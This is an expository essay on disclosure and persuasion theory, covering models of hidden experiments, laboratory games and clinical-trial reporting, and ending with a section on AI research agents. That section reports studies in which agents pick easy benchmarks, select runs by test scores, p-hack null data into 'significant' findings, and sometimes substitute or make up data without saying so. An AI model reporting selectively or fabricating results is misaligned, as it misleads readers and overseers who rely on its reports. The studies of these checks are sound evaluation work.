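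Suppose each company's existing business is equally likely to be worth 4 or 8, and only its manager knows which. The manager can make an investment that loses 1 but whose cash flow would prove what the business is worth. If no company invested, investors would pay 6 for each. The manager of a company worth 8 would rather invest, show the proof and get 7. Investors then pay only 4 for companies that show nothing. Companies are now worth 5.5 on average instead of 6, because half of them have lost 1 to prove their value.

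### Success where it is rarest

Ben-Porath and colleagues also consider an incumbent whose policy affects two issues, such as the economy and foreign affairs. On each issue the policy either succeeds or fails, and the incumbent may or may not be able to prove the result. He shows every success he can prove and no failures. Voters then care about the number of successes.

If an issue is easy, voters who hear nothing about it assume that the policy probably succeeded, so proof of success adds little to their belief. On a hard issue, voters who hear nothing are much more doubtful, so proof raises their belief more. The incumbent therefore favors policies that are more likely to succeed on the hard issue, a tendency Ben-Porath and colleagues call "hitting for the fences".

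They prove the result for policies with equal expected numbers of successes, but the bias can also make him choose a slightly worse policy. Suppose he can prove the result on each issue half the time and cares only about voters' beliefs. He has two policies to choose from:

| Policy | Chance of success on the economy | Chance of success abroad | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 1.00 |
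| B | 55% | 40% | 0.95 |

If voters expected policy A, they would think success on the economy 82 percent likely when he said nothing about it, and success abroad only 5 percent likely. Proving success would then raise their belief by 18 points on the economy and 95 points abroad, so he would secretly switch to B. If voters expect B, proving success raises their belief by 62 points on the economy and 75 points abroad. Switching to A would raise his chance of success on the economy by 35 points and lower it abroad by 30. He stays with B because $0.35\times0.62$ is slightly less than $0.30\times0.75$.

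A duty to disclose fixes this problem only if the incumbent can prove results on both issues. In *The Real Costs of Disclosure*, Edmans, Heinle and Huang (2013) study a company that can disclose some of its information, which they call hard, but not the rest, which they call soft. A policy of disclosing more hard information gives investors more information and makes capital cheaper. But it also leads the manager to improve the hard information at the expense of the soft, for example by cutting investment. The company may therefore do better by disclosing less, even if disclosure is free.

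*Information Versus Investment*, by Terry, Whited and Zakolyukina, estimates a related tradeoff using a model in which managers can misreport earnings or distort investment. They find that the best disclosure regulation is stricter than what they estimate is in force. But regulation strict enough to eliminate misreporting would give managers more reason to distort investment instead.

### When hiding failures encourages effort

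In all these examples, the manager has a project whatever he does. If he must first work to create one, the freedom to hide failures can be useful. Luo (2022), in *Moral Hazard and the Corporate Information Environment*, studies a manager whose hidden effort raises the chance that his company has a new project. Proof of the project's value can arrive only if there is one, and investors who see no proof can't tell whether the project exists.

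Suppose a project is worth 6 or −2 to the company with equal probability, and a company without one is worth 0. A manager with a project always receives proof of its value, and investors think half of all managers have one. If managers must disclose everything, investors can infer from silence that there is no project. A manager with a project then gets 2 on average and a manager without one gets 0, so the reward for having a project is 2.

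If managers may hide failures, three quarters of managers stay silent. Two thirds of the silent ones have no project and the other third are hiding a loss of 2, so investors value silence at −0.67. A manager with a project gets either 6 or −0.67, an average of 2.67, while one without a project gets −0.67, so the reward for having a project rises to 3.33.

Letting managers hide failures encourages effort in two ways. A manager whose project fails loses less than he would if investors knew, and a manager without a project looks as if he might be hiding a failure. Luo proves that if the manager's pay always rises with the share price, letting him choose what to disclose encourages more effort than any other disclosure rule.

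The same freedom would lead the manager to choose projects that are too risky, as Ben-Porath and colleagues found. Luo therefore looks for the rule that encourages the most effort while making him choose the efficient project. This rule requires him to disclose the bad news that most favors the efficient project over the inefficient one. Under some common assumptions about how outcomes vary, he must disclose large potential losses and may hide small ones.

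### A receiver who gains nothing

In Ben-Porath and colleagues' main model, the receiver forms a belief about the outcome, and the sender bears the loss from the distortion. *Costly Evidence and the Value of Commitment* (Preusser 2022) studies a receiver who has to accept or reject a proposal. In one example, a regional government asks an agency to fund a project. The government secretly decides what risks to take in its own investments, which determine the project's quality. It can produce any spread of qualities around a fixed average, but a wider spread costs more. It then sees the quality and can prove it or say nothing.

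A spread of qualities around a fixed average is mathematically the same as a spread of posteriors around a prior. Suppose quality lies between 0 and 1, its average is 0.3, and the agency gains the quality minus 0.5 if it approves. The government, like the prosecutor, then aims no higher than 0.5, so the agency gains nothing. Preusser proves that the agency never does better than if it had decided without any evidence, as long as a wider spread always costs more and the agency believes any proof it sees.

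Like the judge, the agency would gain if it could commit itself to a higher bar. Suppose approval is worth 1 to the government, and a spread costs it four times the expected squared distance from the average. If the bar is $t$, between 0.5 and 0.8, the government aims for a quality of either $t$ or $t-0.5$. It reaches the bar with probability $1.6-2t$, so the agency earns

$$(1.6-2t)(t-0.5).$$

This is highest at a bar of 0.65, where the agency approves 30 percent of projects and gains 0.045 on average.

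If a wide spread is too expensive, the government may respond to a high bar by taking no risks and letting the agency reject an average project. Preusser finds that the agency may then have to compensate the government for taking risks by promising to approve some of the worst projects with some probability. In general, the best rule approves all projects above a quality bar, approves those of very low quality with a fixed probability (possibly zero), and rejects those in between.

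The promise helps the agency only because the agency's rule affects what the government produces. If the range of qualities were fixed, the agency would approve everything above 0.5 without any promise, and earlier work had found that commitment doesn't help the receiver in problems of this kind. Preusser concedes that a judge could hardly promise to convict people who are probably innocent, and sees this as a reason to look for other instruments.

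He also describes a model by Migrow and Severinov (2022), in which the sender must choose between improving a project and producing evidence about it. The receiver gains from commitment in that model too, but the best rule there accepts weak evidence in the project's favor, whereas Preusser's agency rejects projects that only just clear its own threshold.

### Investments that companies give up

Disclosure can also determine whether a company invests at all. A company that needs to sell shares to finance a profitable investment may decide not to invest if investors undervalue its existing assets, because it would be selling the new shares too cheaply. Without any disclosure, the companies with the most valuable assets give up the investment.

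Beyer and Guttman (2010), in *Voluntary disclosure, disclosure bias and real effects*, let the manager report the value of these assets before selling shares. Unlike most senders in the disclosure literature, he can exaggerate, but he faces a penalty that grows with the exaggeration. Investors expect him to exaggerate and work out the true value from his report. If the investment is only moderately profitable, managers whose assets have a low or high value issue a report and invest, while some of those with assets of intermediate value say nothing and give up the investment.

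The middle group stays silent because it would have to exaggerate the most. Exaggerating lets a manager raise the same money by selling a smaller share of the company. Suppose he needs to raise 10 for an investment that will return 12. If his company owns nothing else, convincing investors that it owns assets worth 1 saves him 0.77. If it owns assets worth 100, convincing them that the assets are worth 101 saves him only 0.09.

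A manager whose assets are worth nothing doesn't exaggerate, since investors can't take him for anyone worse. Managers with more valuable assets have to exaggerate enough to set themselves apart from companies whose assets are worth slightly less. The exaggeration needed at first grows with the value of the assets, but very valuable companies need less because others have little temptation to imitate them. The cost is therefore highest for companies with assets of intermediate value, and it can exceed their profit from the investment.

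In *Voluntary disclosure, manipulation and real effects*, the published version of the model, Beyer and Guttman let managers manipulate their reports through poor investment, financing or operating decisions. This manipulation is a second distortion, in addition to the investments that companies give up.

Silence can also deprive a company of information it needs. Share prices reflect what traders have found out, and managers can use those prices to decide whether to invest. Lassak (2024), in *Voluntary Disclosure, Price Informativeness, and Efficient Investment*, finds that when disclosure is voluntary, traders with private information trade less after a company stays silent. The price then contains less information for the manager, who invests less efficiently. This loss can outweigh the benefits gained when the company does disclose.

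## What laboratory games and clinical-trial records show

The results so far depend on the assumptions that senders know how to use commitment and that receivers draw the right conclusions from silence. Economists have tested both assumptions by paying people to play persuasion games. Clinical-trial records provide evidence about how often real receivers can find out which experiments a sender ran.

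### Reporting plans that might not bind

In *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2021) gave 384 students at New York University a version of the prosecutor's problem and varied how firmly a promise bound the sender. In each round, a ball is drawn at random from an urn with one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver earns $2 if she guesses its color correctly. The sender earns $2 if she guesses red, whatever the ball's color.

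Before a ball is drawn, the sender sets a reporting plan, which gives the chance of sending "red", "blue" or a blank message for each color. He then learns the color and can revise the plan. The receiver sees the original plan and the message, but not the revision. The message comes from the original plan with a known probability, and otherwise from the revised one. This probability measures the sender's commitment, and Fréchette and colleagues set it at 20, 80 or 100 percent. In half of the treatments the sender could send any message, and in the other half he could send only the ball's true color or a blank. Each student played 25 rounds of a single treatment, with partners reshuffled every round, and the analysis uses the last ten.

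With full commitment, the sender's best plan gets the receiver to guess red for every red ball and half of the blue ones. If he can lie, he calls these balls "red". If he can't, he sends a blank for these balls and "blue" for the rest, so he never proves that a ball is red, even though he wants her to guess red.

With 80 percent commitment, a sender who can lie should plan to call only 3/8 of the blue balls red. He will call all of them red in the 20 percent of cases where he can revise his plan, so overall he calls half of them red. The prosecutor offset known tampering in the same way, by ordering a stricter test.

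With little commitment, the theory predicts that senders will disclose everything if messages are verifiable and convey no information if they are not. More commitment should therefore make verifiable messages less informative and unverifiable ones more informative. Informativeness in the table is the correlation between the ball's color and the guess of an ideal receiver, who applies Bayes' rule to the senders' actual behavior.

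| Commitment | Verifiable, predicted | Verifiable, observed | Unverifiable, predicted | Unverifiable, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 80% | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.34 |

Raising commitment from 20 to 100 percent changed informativeness in the predicted directions, but by less than predicted. Unverifiable messages became more informative by about two thirds of the predicted amount, while verifiable messages became less informative by only a quarter of the predicted amount. The same senders also changed their behavior within a round. When they had 80 percent commitment and could lie, the informativeness of their plans fell from 0.43 to 0.02 after revision. When they couldn't lie, it rose from 0.83 to 0.99.

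The theory is least accurate in the bottom row. A sender with full commitment should convey the same information whether or not he can lie, yet senders conveyed more than twice as much when they couldn't lie. Fréchette and colleagues trace much of this gap to what they call commitment blindness, or planning as if the plan would not bind. In the treatment with 80 percent commitment and freedom to lie, 30 percent of the strategies involved calling nearly every ball red both before and after the draw, so the receiver learned almost nothing. In the matching treatment without lying, 33 percent involved proving the red balls and leaving the blue ones blank at both stages, so she learned nearly everything. Only 46 percent of the strategies in the first treatment and 23 percent in the second resembled the predicted ones. The experiment can't establish why some senders planned as if they weren't committed.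 They may have misunderstood commitment, misjudged the receivers, or simply copied into the first stage what they intended to do in the second.

The receivers' behavior explains a smaller part of the gap. Most receivers guessed red once the evidence passed a personal threshold, which was not always even odds. Against these receivers, the most profitable plan with full commitment had an informativeness of 0.60 if the sender could lie and 0.75 if he couldn't. The observed average of 0.77 for verifiable messages was therefore close to the most profitable level, although individual senders varied widely. The commitment outcome leaves the receiver exactly indifferent, but a sender who faces people with different thresholds does better by giving stronger evidence.

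This experiment tests the value of commitment, but not whether a public test can replace it. Under full commitment, the message goes out automatically, so the sender never holds a result he could hide. When he can revise his plan, he has learned the color itself, like the prosecutor who already knows who is guilty. Senders also didn't pay for tests or run extra ones in secret. A direct experiment would let the sender choose a test in public, see its result in private, and then decide whether to show it.

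### Letting the sender pick the evidence

In *Persuasion Bias in Science* (Degan, Li and Xie, 2019), the sender chooses what to investigate and may have some information beforehand. The sender is a researcher who wants an evaluator to approve a project at two sites. Each site is equally likely to be worth 50 points or nothing. The researcher tests one site, and the evaluator sees the result but not which site it came from. She then either rejects the project or approves it at a cost of 10, 40 or 70 points.

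In the first half of each session, the researcher chooses which of two sites to test without knowing the value of either. In the second half, he first privately learns the value of one site. He should test that site if it is good and the other one if it is not. This raises the chance of a good result from 1/2 to 3/4, but it lowers the project's expected value after a good result from 75 points to 67, and after a bad result from 25 points to 0.

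Researchers chose the right site 84 percent of the time, and a third of them chose correctly in every round. Evaluators had more trouble. The table shows how often they approved in the two cases where the researcher's private knowledge should have reversed their decision. Eighteen evaluators faced other students, and another 18 faced a computer that always picked the better site to test.

| Cost and result | What the researcher knows | Approval in theory | Facing students | Facing a computer |
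|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, bad result | Nothing | 100% | 60% | 88% |
| 10, bad result | One site's value | 0% | 43% | 37% |
| 70, good result | Nothing | 100% | 51% | 65% |
| 70, good result | One site's value | 0% | 46% | 46% |

The evaluators became more skeptical in every row where they should have, but not by nearly enough. They reacted more strongly to the computer, perhaps because they knew exactly how it would choose or because they had no wish to be kind to it. But the groups are small, and because every session ran the two halves in the same order, practice could explain some of the change.

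Because of this weak skepticism, the researcher gained from private knowledge that was predicted to hurt him. At a cost of 70, a fully rational evaluator would approve half of the projects when the researcher knew nothing and none when he knew one site's value. At the approval rates that Degan and colleagues observed among students, a researcher who always picks the better site to test would raise his chance of approval from 29 to 37 percent. The evaluators still gained from his private knowledge when the cost was low or intermediate, because a bad result was then more informative, but they lost when the cost was high.

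*Communication with Partially Verifiable Information* (Burdea, Montero and Sefton, 2023) tested whether a receiver can protect herself by choosing what to check, using 540 subjects at the University of Nottingham. The sender holds two cards, each with a value from 1 to 9, and can claim any values. The receiver wants to accept only if the true sum is at least 11, while the sender always wants her to accept. In one version she sees only his claim. In the others she also sees one card, which either she or the sender selects.

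Without seeing a card, receivers made the right decision 52 percent of the time, slightly less than the 56 percent they would have achieved by always rejecting. Seeing one card raised this to 78 percent when they chose it and 77 percent when the sender did. With a lower bar of 9, receivers were right 64 percent of the time without a card, 87 percent when they chose the card and 83 percent when the sender did. The difference between receiver and sender choice was not statistically significant in either case.

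Control over the evidence mattered so little partly because senders almost always showed the higher card, so a receiver who saw a 6 could infer that the other card was no higher. When receivers chose, they checked the lower of the two claims about a third of the time and mostly accepted if the card matched the claim. Few senders became honest in either version. With a bar of 11, they admitted to a bad hand in only about a fifth of cases even when the receiver could see a card.

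The theory allows more than one equilibrium when the sender selects the card. In one, the receiver gains nothing from seeing it, and in the best one, she decides correctly 81 percent of the time with a bar of 11. The students came close to the best equilibrium, which is some reason to doubt the very uninformative equilibria that also appear in models of hidden experiments. But Burdea and colleagues required the sender to show exactly one card, and everyone knew that there were two, so the receivers never had to interpret silence or guess how many results the sender had.

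People seem to find silence hardest to interpret. According to Fréchette and colleagues, earlier experiments on verifiable disclosure typically found that senders reveal less than unraveling predicts, and in one of them receivers were not suspicious enough of a sender who reported nothing. Field studies of nutrition labels and restaurant hygiene grades also found that unraveling fails. Practice with feedback brings players closer to the prediction. Farina and colleagues' receivers were also too trusting, discounting selected evidence too little. In many of the models above, a sender who can hide experiments loses his commitment payoff because the receiver suspects him. If real receivers are less suspicious, the sender probably loses less than those models imply, and the receiver gets less protection.

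### How often readers can see every trial

Players in a laboratory game know exactly what the sender could have done, but doctors reading about a drug have to rely on journals and public registers. The US Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 requires sponsors of certain trials to use the government register ClinicalTrials.gov. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* explains that they must register within 21 days of enrolling the first patient and post summary results within 12 months of the trial's primary completion date. If everyone complied, doctors would know about each covered trial long before its result, and a missing result would be easy to notice after the deadline.

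The law had its clearest effect on trials that companies used to win approval. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* compares neuropsychiatric drug trials covered by the law with earlier ones that were not.

| | Trials before the law | Trials under the law |
|---|---|---|
| On the register | 65 of 101 | 41 of 41 |
| Results on the register | 10 of 101 | 41 of 41 |
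| Positive trials unpublished or published misleadingly | 0 of 72 | 0 of 35 |
| Other trials unpublished | 10 of 29 | 0 of 6 |
| Other trials published misleadingly | 7 of 29 | 1 of 6 |

The earlier trials are consistent with a sender who shows successes and hides failures. All 72 positive trials were published in journals without a misleading interpretation, compared with 12 of the 29 others. The FDA had these trials when it approved the drugs, so they were public experiments for the regulator but partly hidden from doctors.

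The improvement in publication is less certain than the improvement in registration, because only six of the later trials were not positive. If the chance of going unpublished had stayed at 10 in 29 for each trial, there would still have been about an 8 percent chance that all six would be published.

These are also the trials with the best chance of full reporting. By July 2024, ClinicalTrials.gov listed more than 500,000 studies, but according to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*, the law's requirements don't apply to most of them. Exempt studies include observational research and phase 1 drug trials, which come before larger trials. A company can therefore learn from an early trial without having to report what it learned, which makes it an informed sender when it chooses which later trial to register.

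Most trial results are not posted to the register when no law requires it. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found 1,468 trials, about nine in ten of those due, without posted results in October 2020, more than 395 days after their primary completion date. The study's tracking tool counted only 4 of the due trials as covered by the US law. The true number was probably higher, because a federal court had extended the law that February to trials conducted between 2007 and 2017. Some of the missing results may have appeared in journals, so the count does not show how many were kept secret.

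Even when a trial's results are posted, the published article may not match them. Talebi, Redberg and Ross (2020), in *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications*, examined late-stage trials published in high-impact journals in 2016 and the first half of 2017. In 74 percent of them, at least one result in the article differed from the register. These differences could be clerical errors or deliberate changes. They matter for models in which the sender can withhold a finding but not alter it, because a reader who sees only the article can't be sure that it matches the data.

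A missing result is also weaker evidence of bad news than in the simplest models. *Evaluation of Oncology Trial Results Reporting Over a 10-Year Period* lists other possible reasons for not publishing, such as a lack of resources to write up the study, limited journal space, and editors who don't want trials that stopped early. Readers then face the problem in Dye's model, where some senders are silent because they have nothing to disclose. Register data alone can't separate these cases, since nobody outside the trial knows what an unreported result would have been. The neuropsychiatric comparison could separate them because each trial's outcome had been classified even when no article appeared. Registers also can't count trials that sponsors never entered.

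Compliance figures are even weaker evidence of whether a duty to report leaves readers better informed. Under the irrelevance theorem, a sponsor responds to such a duty by running a different trial, so reporting could become complete while readers learned no more than before. In the neuropsychiatric sample, the share of positive trials rose from 71 percent before the law to 85 percent under it. Sponsors who can no longer hide a failed trial might avoid trials that are likely to fail, but a difference this size could easily be chance, and the later drugs may have been better. To test the theorem's prediction, researchers would have to compare trial designs for similar drugs before and after the duty took effect.

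## AI agents that choose their own experiments

A trial register can't show what an unreported trial found. AI research agents are easier to check, because an evaluator can log every experiment an agent runs and then run the agent again from the start.

### How well models choose experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well language models design experiments and draw conclusions from them. It uses eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing data to train a language model. The model being tested describes each experiment in words. A second model, the same in every run, writes the code, runs it and reports the results, so the tested model's programming skill doesn't affect the comparison. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. The tested model sees its scores on one set of data and chooses one solution to submit. Only that solution's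 score on data the model has never seen counts.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, had at least two attempt each problem under the same limits, and kept the best attempt. They then compared how much computing time 20 models and the experts needed to reach the same score. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best. It was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much per run. Among leading models, efficiency relative to the experts has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

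These problems come with a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring rule on four of them, the ratio fell by about half for both models they tried, although four problems are too few to make the drop statistically significant. The models also didn't choose which question to study. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a related skill by asking models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for other human researchers.

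The models were worse than the experts at judging whether an improvement was real. In the strongest human attempts, the experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any single gain smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. An agent that keeps the best of many noisy scores will overstate its results even if it has no interest in anyone's decision. TasteVal corrects for this by computing the final score on unseen data, but readers of an ordinary research paper may have no such check.

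### Which benchmarks and runs they report

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, examined Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that carry out a research project and write the paper. They invented a classification problem that could not have appeared in either system's training data. They then built 20 benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) of increasing difficulty, gave them random names, and asked each system to pick four.

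Agent Laboratory chose the first four benchmarks on the list in 82 percent of the runs in which it made a choice, however the list was ordered, which looks like carelessness. The AI Scientist v2 chose fairly evenly across five difficulty levels until Luo and colleagues showed it the best previous score on each benchmark. The share of its choices from the easiest level then rose from 18 to 47 percent.

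To find out which runs the systems would report, Luo and colleagues gave each system's selection step five candidate projects, ranked by their performance on training and validation data. They then reversed the test scores, so that the project with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. The share of trials in which the system picked that project rose from 0 to 49 percent for The AI Scientist v2 and from 1 to 10 percent for Agent Laboratory. Selecting on test scores makes a method look better than it is. Luo and colleagues found no sign that either system trained on the test data or deliberately reported only flattering measures.

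Both systems ran on models from 2025 or earlier, but current agents also report selectively when the request encourages it. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four agents simulated data from an employment program that had no effect on any outcome, and asked for a "compelling, defensible finding". A finding is conventionally significant if its p-value, the probability of a result at least that strong when there is no effect, is at most 0.05. A single test chosen in advance would produce a significant finding in 5 percent of datasets. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant finding in 54 percent, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 74 percent, GPT-6.1-Sol in 88 percent and GPT-6-Luna in 98 percent.

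The same agent can behave differently on another task. Sonnet 5.5 declined a request for the most compelling result in data from a well-known study of the minimum wage and fast-food jobs, writing that "picking the smallest p-value from about 30 looks would overstate the evidence". It did not choose its analysis based on how significant the result looked.

A persuasion game assumes that the sender wants the receiver to act in a particular way, but these studies don't establish that the agents wanted this. A habit of taking the first items on a list, a selection step with access to test scores, or a prompt to produce something compelling would be enough to explain the agents' reports. The theory's predictions about which experiments a sender will choose may therefore not apply to these agents. Its account of what a reader should infer still applies, because the reader only needs to know how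 likely the agent is to produce a given report in each state, whatever the reason. None of these studies tests a persuasion theorem, so every match between their findings and the theory below is an inference.

### Whether the reader sees the experiments

In TasteVal, monitoring models read every experiment description and every report. If readers had a record like this, the agent's experiments would be public and the equivalence theorem would apply. But the record would not make the agent choose a demanding test. Readers would see that The AI Scientist v2 had picked easy benchmarks, but would still have only those results.

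Someone who reads only the finished paper is closer to a receiver who can't see the experiment. Luo and colleagues tested how much such a reader misses by asking a language model to check the two systems' projects for flaws. Half of the projects had the flaw it was checking for. The model was right 51 percent of the time with the paper alone, which is about chance, and 74 percent of the time when it also had the logs and code. It caught 32 percent of selective reporting cases from the paper alone and 67 percent with the logs and code, while the false alarm rate stayed at about a quarter.

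Under Escudé's result for covert experiments, the reader should treat a finding as the weakest evidence that could have earned the same label. In the fast-food data, Gunsilius and colleagues found that the p-values GPT-6-Luna reported bunched just below 0.05. A strategic sender who needed only the label "significant" would produce this pattern, but so would an agent that kept searching until it passed the usual threshold.

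### Whether the reader can reproduce the result

The theory also assumes that the sender can't forge a finding, and some of the papers in Luo and colleagues' study violate that assumption. In 5 of 20 projects, The AI Scientist v2 used only part of the data it was given or made up its own, and its papers sometimes didn't mention this. In three of these projects it reported 100 percent accuracy, although Luo and colleagues had deliberately mislabeled enough of the data to limit accuracy to 70 or 80 percent. A reader who can't check the data is like the judge whose prosecutor can write "flagged" on any file. Access to the code and the original data could let her catch the substitution.

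Rerunning the code doesn't reveal selection, however, because a setup chosen for giving the desired answer may well give it again, as *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) points out. Fresh data are a better check. Gunsilius and colleagues took the analyses GPT-6-Luna had chosen and ran them on new simulated data with no effect. Between 4 and 6 percent of the results were significant, about as many as expected by chance. The analyses were sound, but the agent had chosen them after seeing their results.

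### Whether the reader knows how many analyses there were

Dai and colleagues guarantee the commitment payoff when the reader knows how many experiments an agent could run. With research agents, that number is hard to guess. In 200 runs on the fast-food data, with the labels shuffled so that there was nothing to find, GPT-6.1-Sol counted from 12 to 1,252 tests. Agents often corrected for multiple tests somewhere in their reports. But in the simulations with no effect, the openings of those reports gave the corrected figure for only 7 to 25 percent of significant findings, depending on the agent.

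Arieli and Stewart found that a sender can still get the commitment payoff when the number of experiments is hidden, but their result probably doesn't apply to AI agents. Their sender makes each test stricter to offset the reader's suspicion, and none of these studies shows an agent doing that. In their model, test results are also independent given the state, whereas the results of many analyses of one dataset are not. Felgenhauer and Schulte's conclusion that nobody can persuade when trials are free seems to fit agents better, since an agent can run another analysis for almost nothing.

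Gunsilius and colleagues' figures let us compute how close GPT-6-Luna comes to that limit. They repeated the simulation with a program that raised employment by 6.2 percentage points. They also developed a check that uses the ability to restart an agent. They rerun it on random portions of the data and measure how much more often it picks the same analysis when the result looks favorable than it does overall. Multiplying the reported p-value by that ratio corrects for the selection. The table shows what a reader should believe after a significant result if she initially thought the program equally likely to have a 6.2-point effect or none.

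| Source of the significant result | How often it occurs if the program works | How often it occurs if it doesn't | Reader's belief that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test chosen in advance | 78.8% | 5% | 94% |
| GPT-6-Luna's chosen finding | 100% | 98% | 51% |
| GPT-6-Luna's finding, if it survives the check | 49.5% | 2% | 96% |

On its own, GPT-6-Luna's finding is about as uninformative as a forensic test that flags everybody. The check makes it informative again, but about half of the effective programs fail the check.

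A reader who knew the number of analyses would still not know how much to discount the result. In one run on the fast-food data, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 analyses, and its correction for that number raised the p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. The correction based on rerunning the agent raised it only to 0.053, because the agent would often have chosen the same analysis.

### Whether the agent already had a view of the answer

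An agent may be able to guess a result before running the experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the scores of earlier experiments in the same run. The best models' errors were about halfway between the error from guessing that the last score would repeat and the minimum that random variation allows. Such an agent resembles Hedlund's sender with a private estimate, but it would have reason to signal through its choice of experiment only if it had a stake in what readers believe and they could see the choice. Neither Jaffe and Sherburn nor the studies of selective reporting test for such signaling.

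An agent analyzing existing data learns more than that before it decides what to report. In 98 percent of its runs in the fast-food study, GPT-6-Luna tried out an analysis before writing any script. By then the agent is closer to a sender who knows the state and only decides what to disclose, so it no longer has the ignorance that made the uninformed prosecutor persuasive.

Opinions assigned in the prompt have had less effect on newer models. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) had agents play researchers who were for or against immigration and analyze whether immigration reduces support for welfare. When Gunsilius and colleagues repeated this with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 13 of 18 anti-immigration agents and 9 of 19 pro-immigration agents found significant results that fit their roles. No agents found such results when they repeated it with Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna.

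Direct instructions can change the conclusion an agent writes. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), telling two agents to choose the defensible result closest to a hypothesis barely moved their estimates, but it reversed one agent's written conclusion. A reader who can check the estimates should therefore give them more weight than the conclusion.

### Whether the reader discounts enough

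Most studies that place language models in persuasion games have the sender write messages rather than choose experiments. *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) imposed commitment on the sender and reproduced classic results in dialogues about recommendation letters, court cases and policing. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) argues that models in actual use differ because they usually speak after seeing the relevant information and can't bind themselves to a reporting policy that outsiders can verify. *Information Bargaining* (2025) compared five models with theoretical predictions and found only two, both reasoning models, accurate enough to use.

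The receivers in these games often seem too easy to persuade. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) had models argue for a claim and measured how far another model's stance moved on a seven-point scale. DeepSeek-R1 moved one model by 0.23 points with a single message and 1.27 over three rounds, and moved another by 1.48 with a single message. If stance rises in proportion to belief, then under the averaging rule a Bayesian reader who expects one-sided arguments should not move toward the sender's side on average. Shifts this large therefore suggest that the receivers discount the arguments too little, though this is an inference, and both receivers are small, older models.

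*Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) comes closer to a disclosure game. The sender knows 12 or 24 facts about, say, a used car, and decides which to mention. The receiver can pay to check some of them and then estimates them all. In a version where the receiver automatically learned the truth about anything the sender mentioned, the sender largely stopped fabricating and left out unfavorable facts instead.

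The receiver was less pessimistic about missing facts in that version than when claims were harder to check. Unraveling implies the opposite, because a sender who could have proved anything favorable should be judged most harshly for silence. Mahmud and colleagues also measured pessimism in the main game, on a scale where 0 means filling every gap with the average value. With 12 facts, the five models they tested scored between 0.03 and 0.10. Some leniency is reasonable, since each claim cost the sender something and he might have stayed silent to save money. But human receivers in the laboratory also discounted selected evidence too little, so a language model reading an agent's report may not be as skeptical as the theory assumes.
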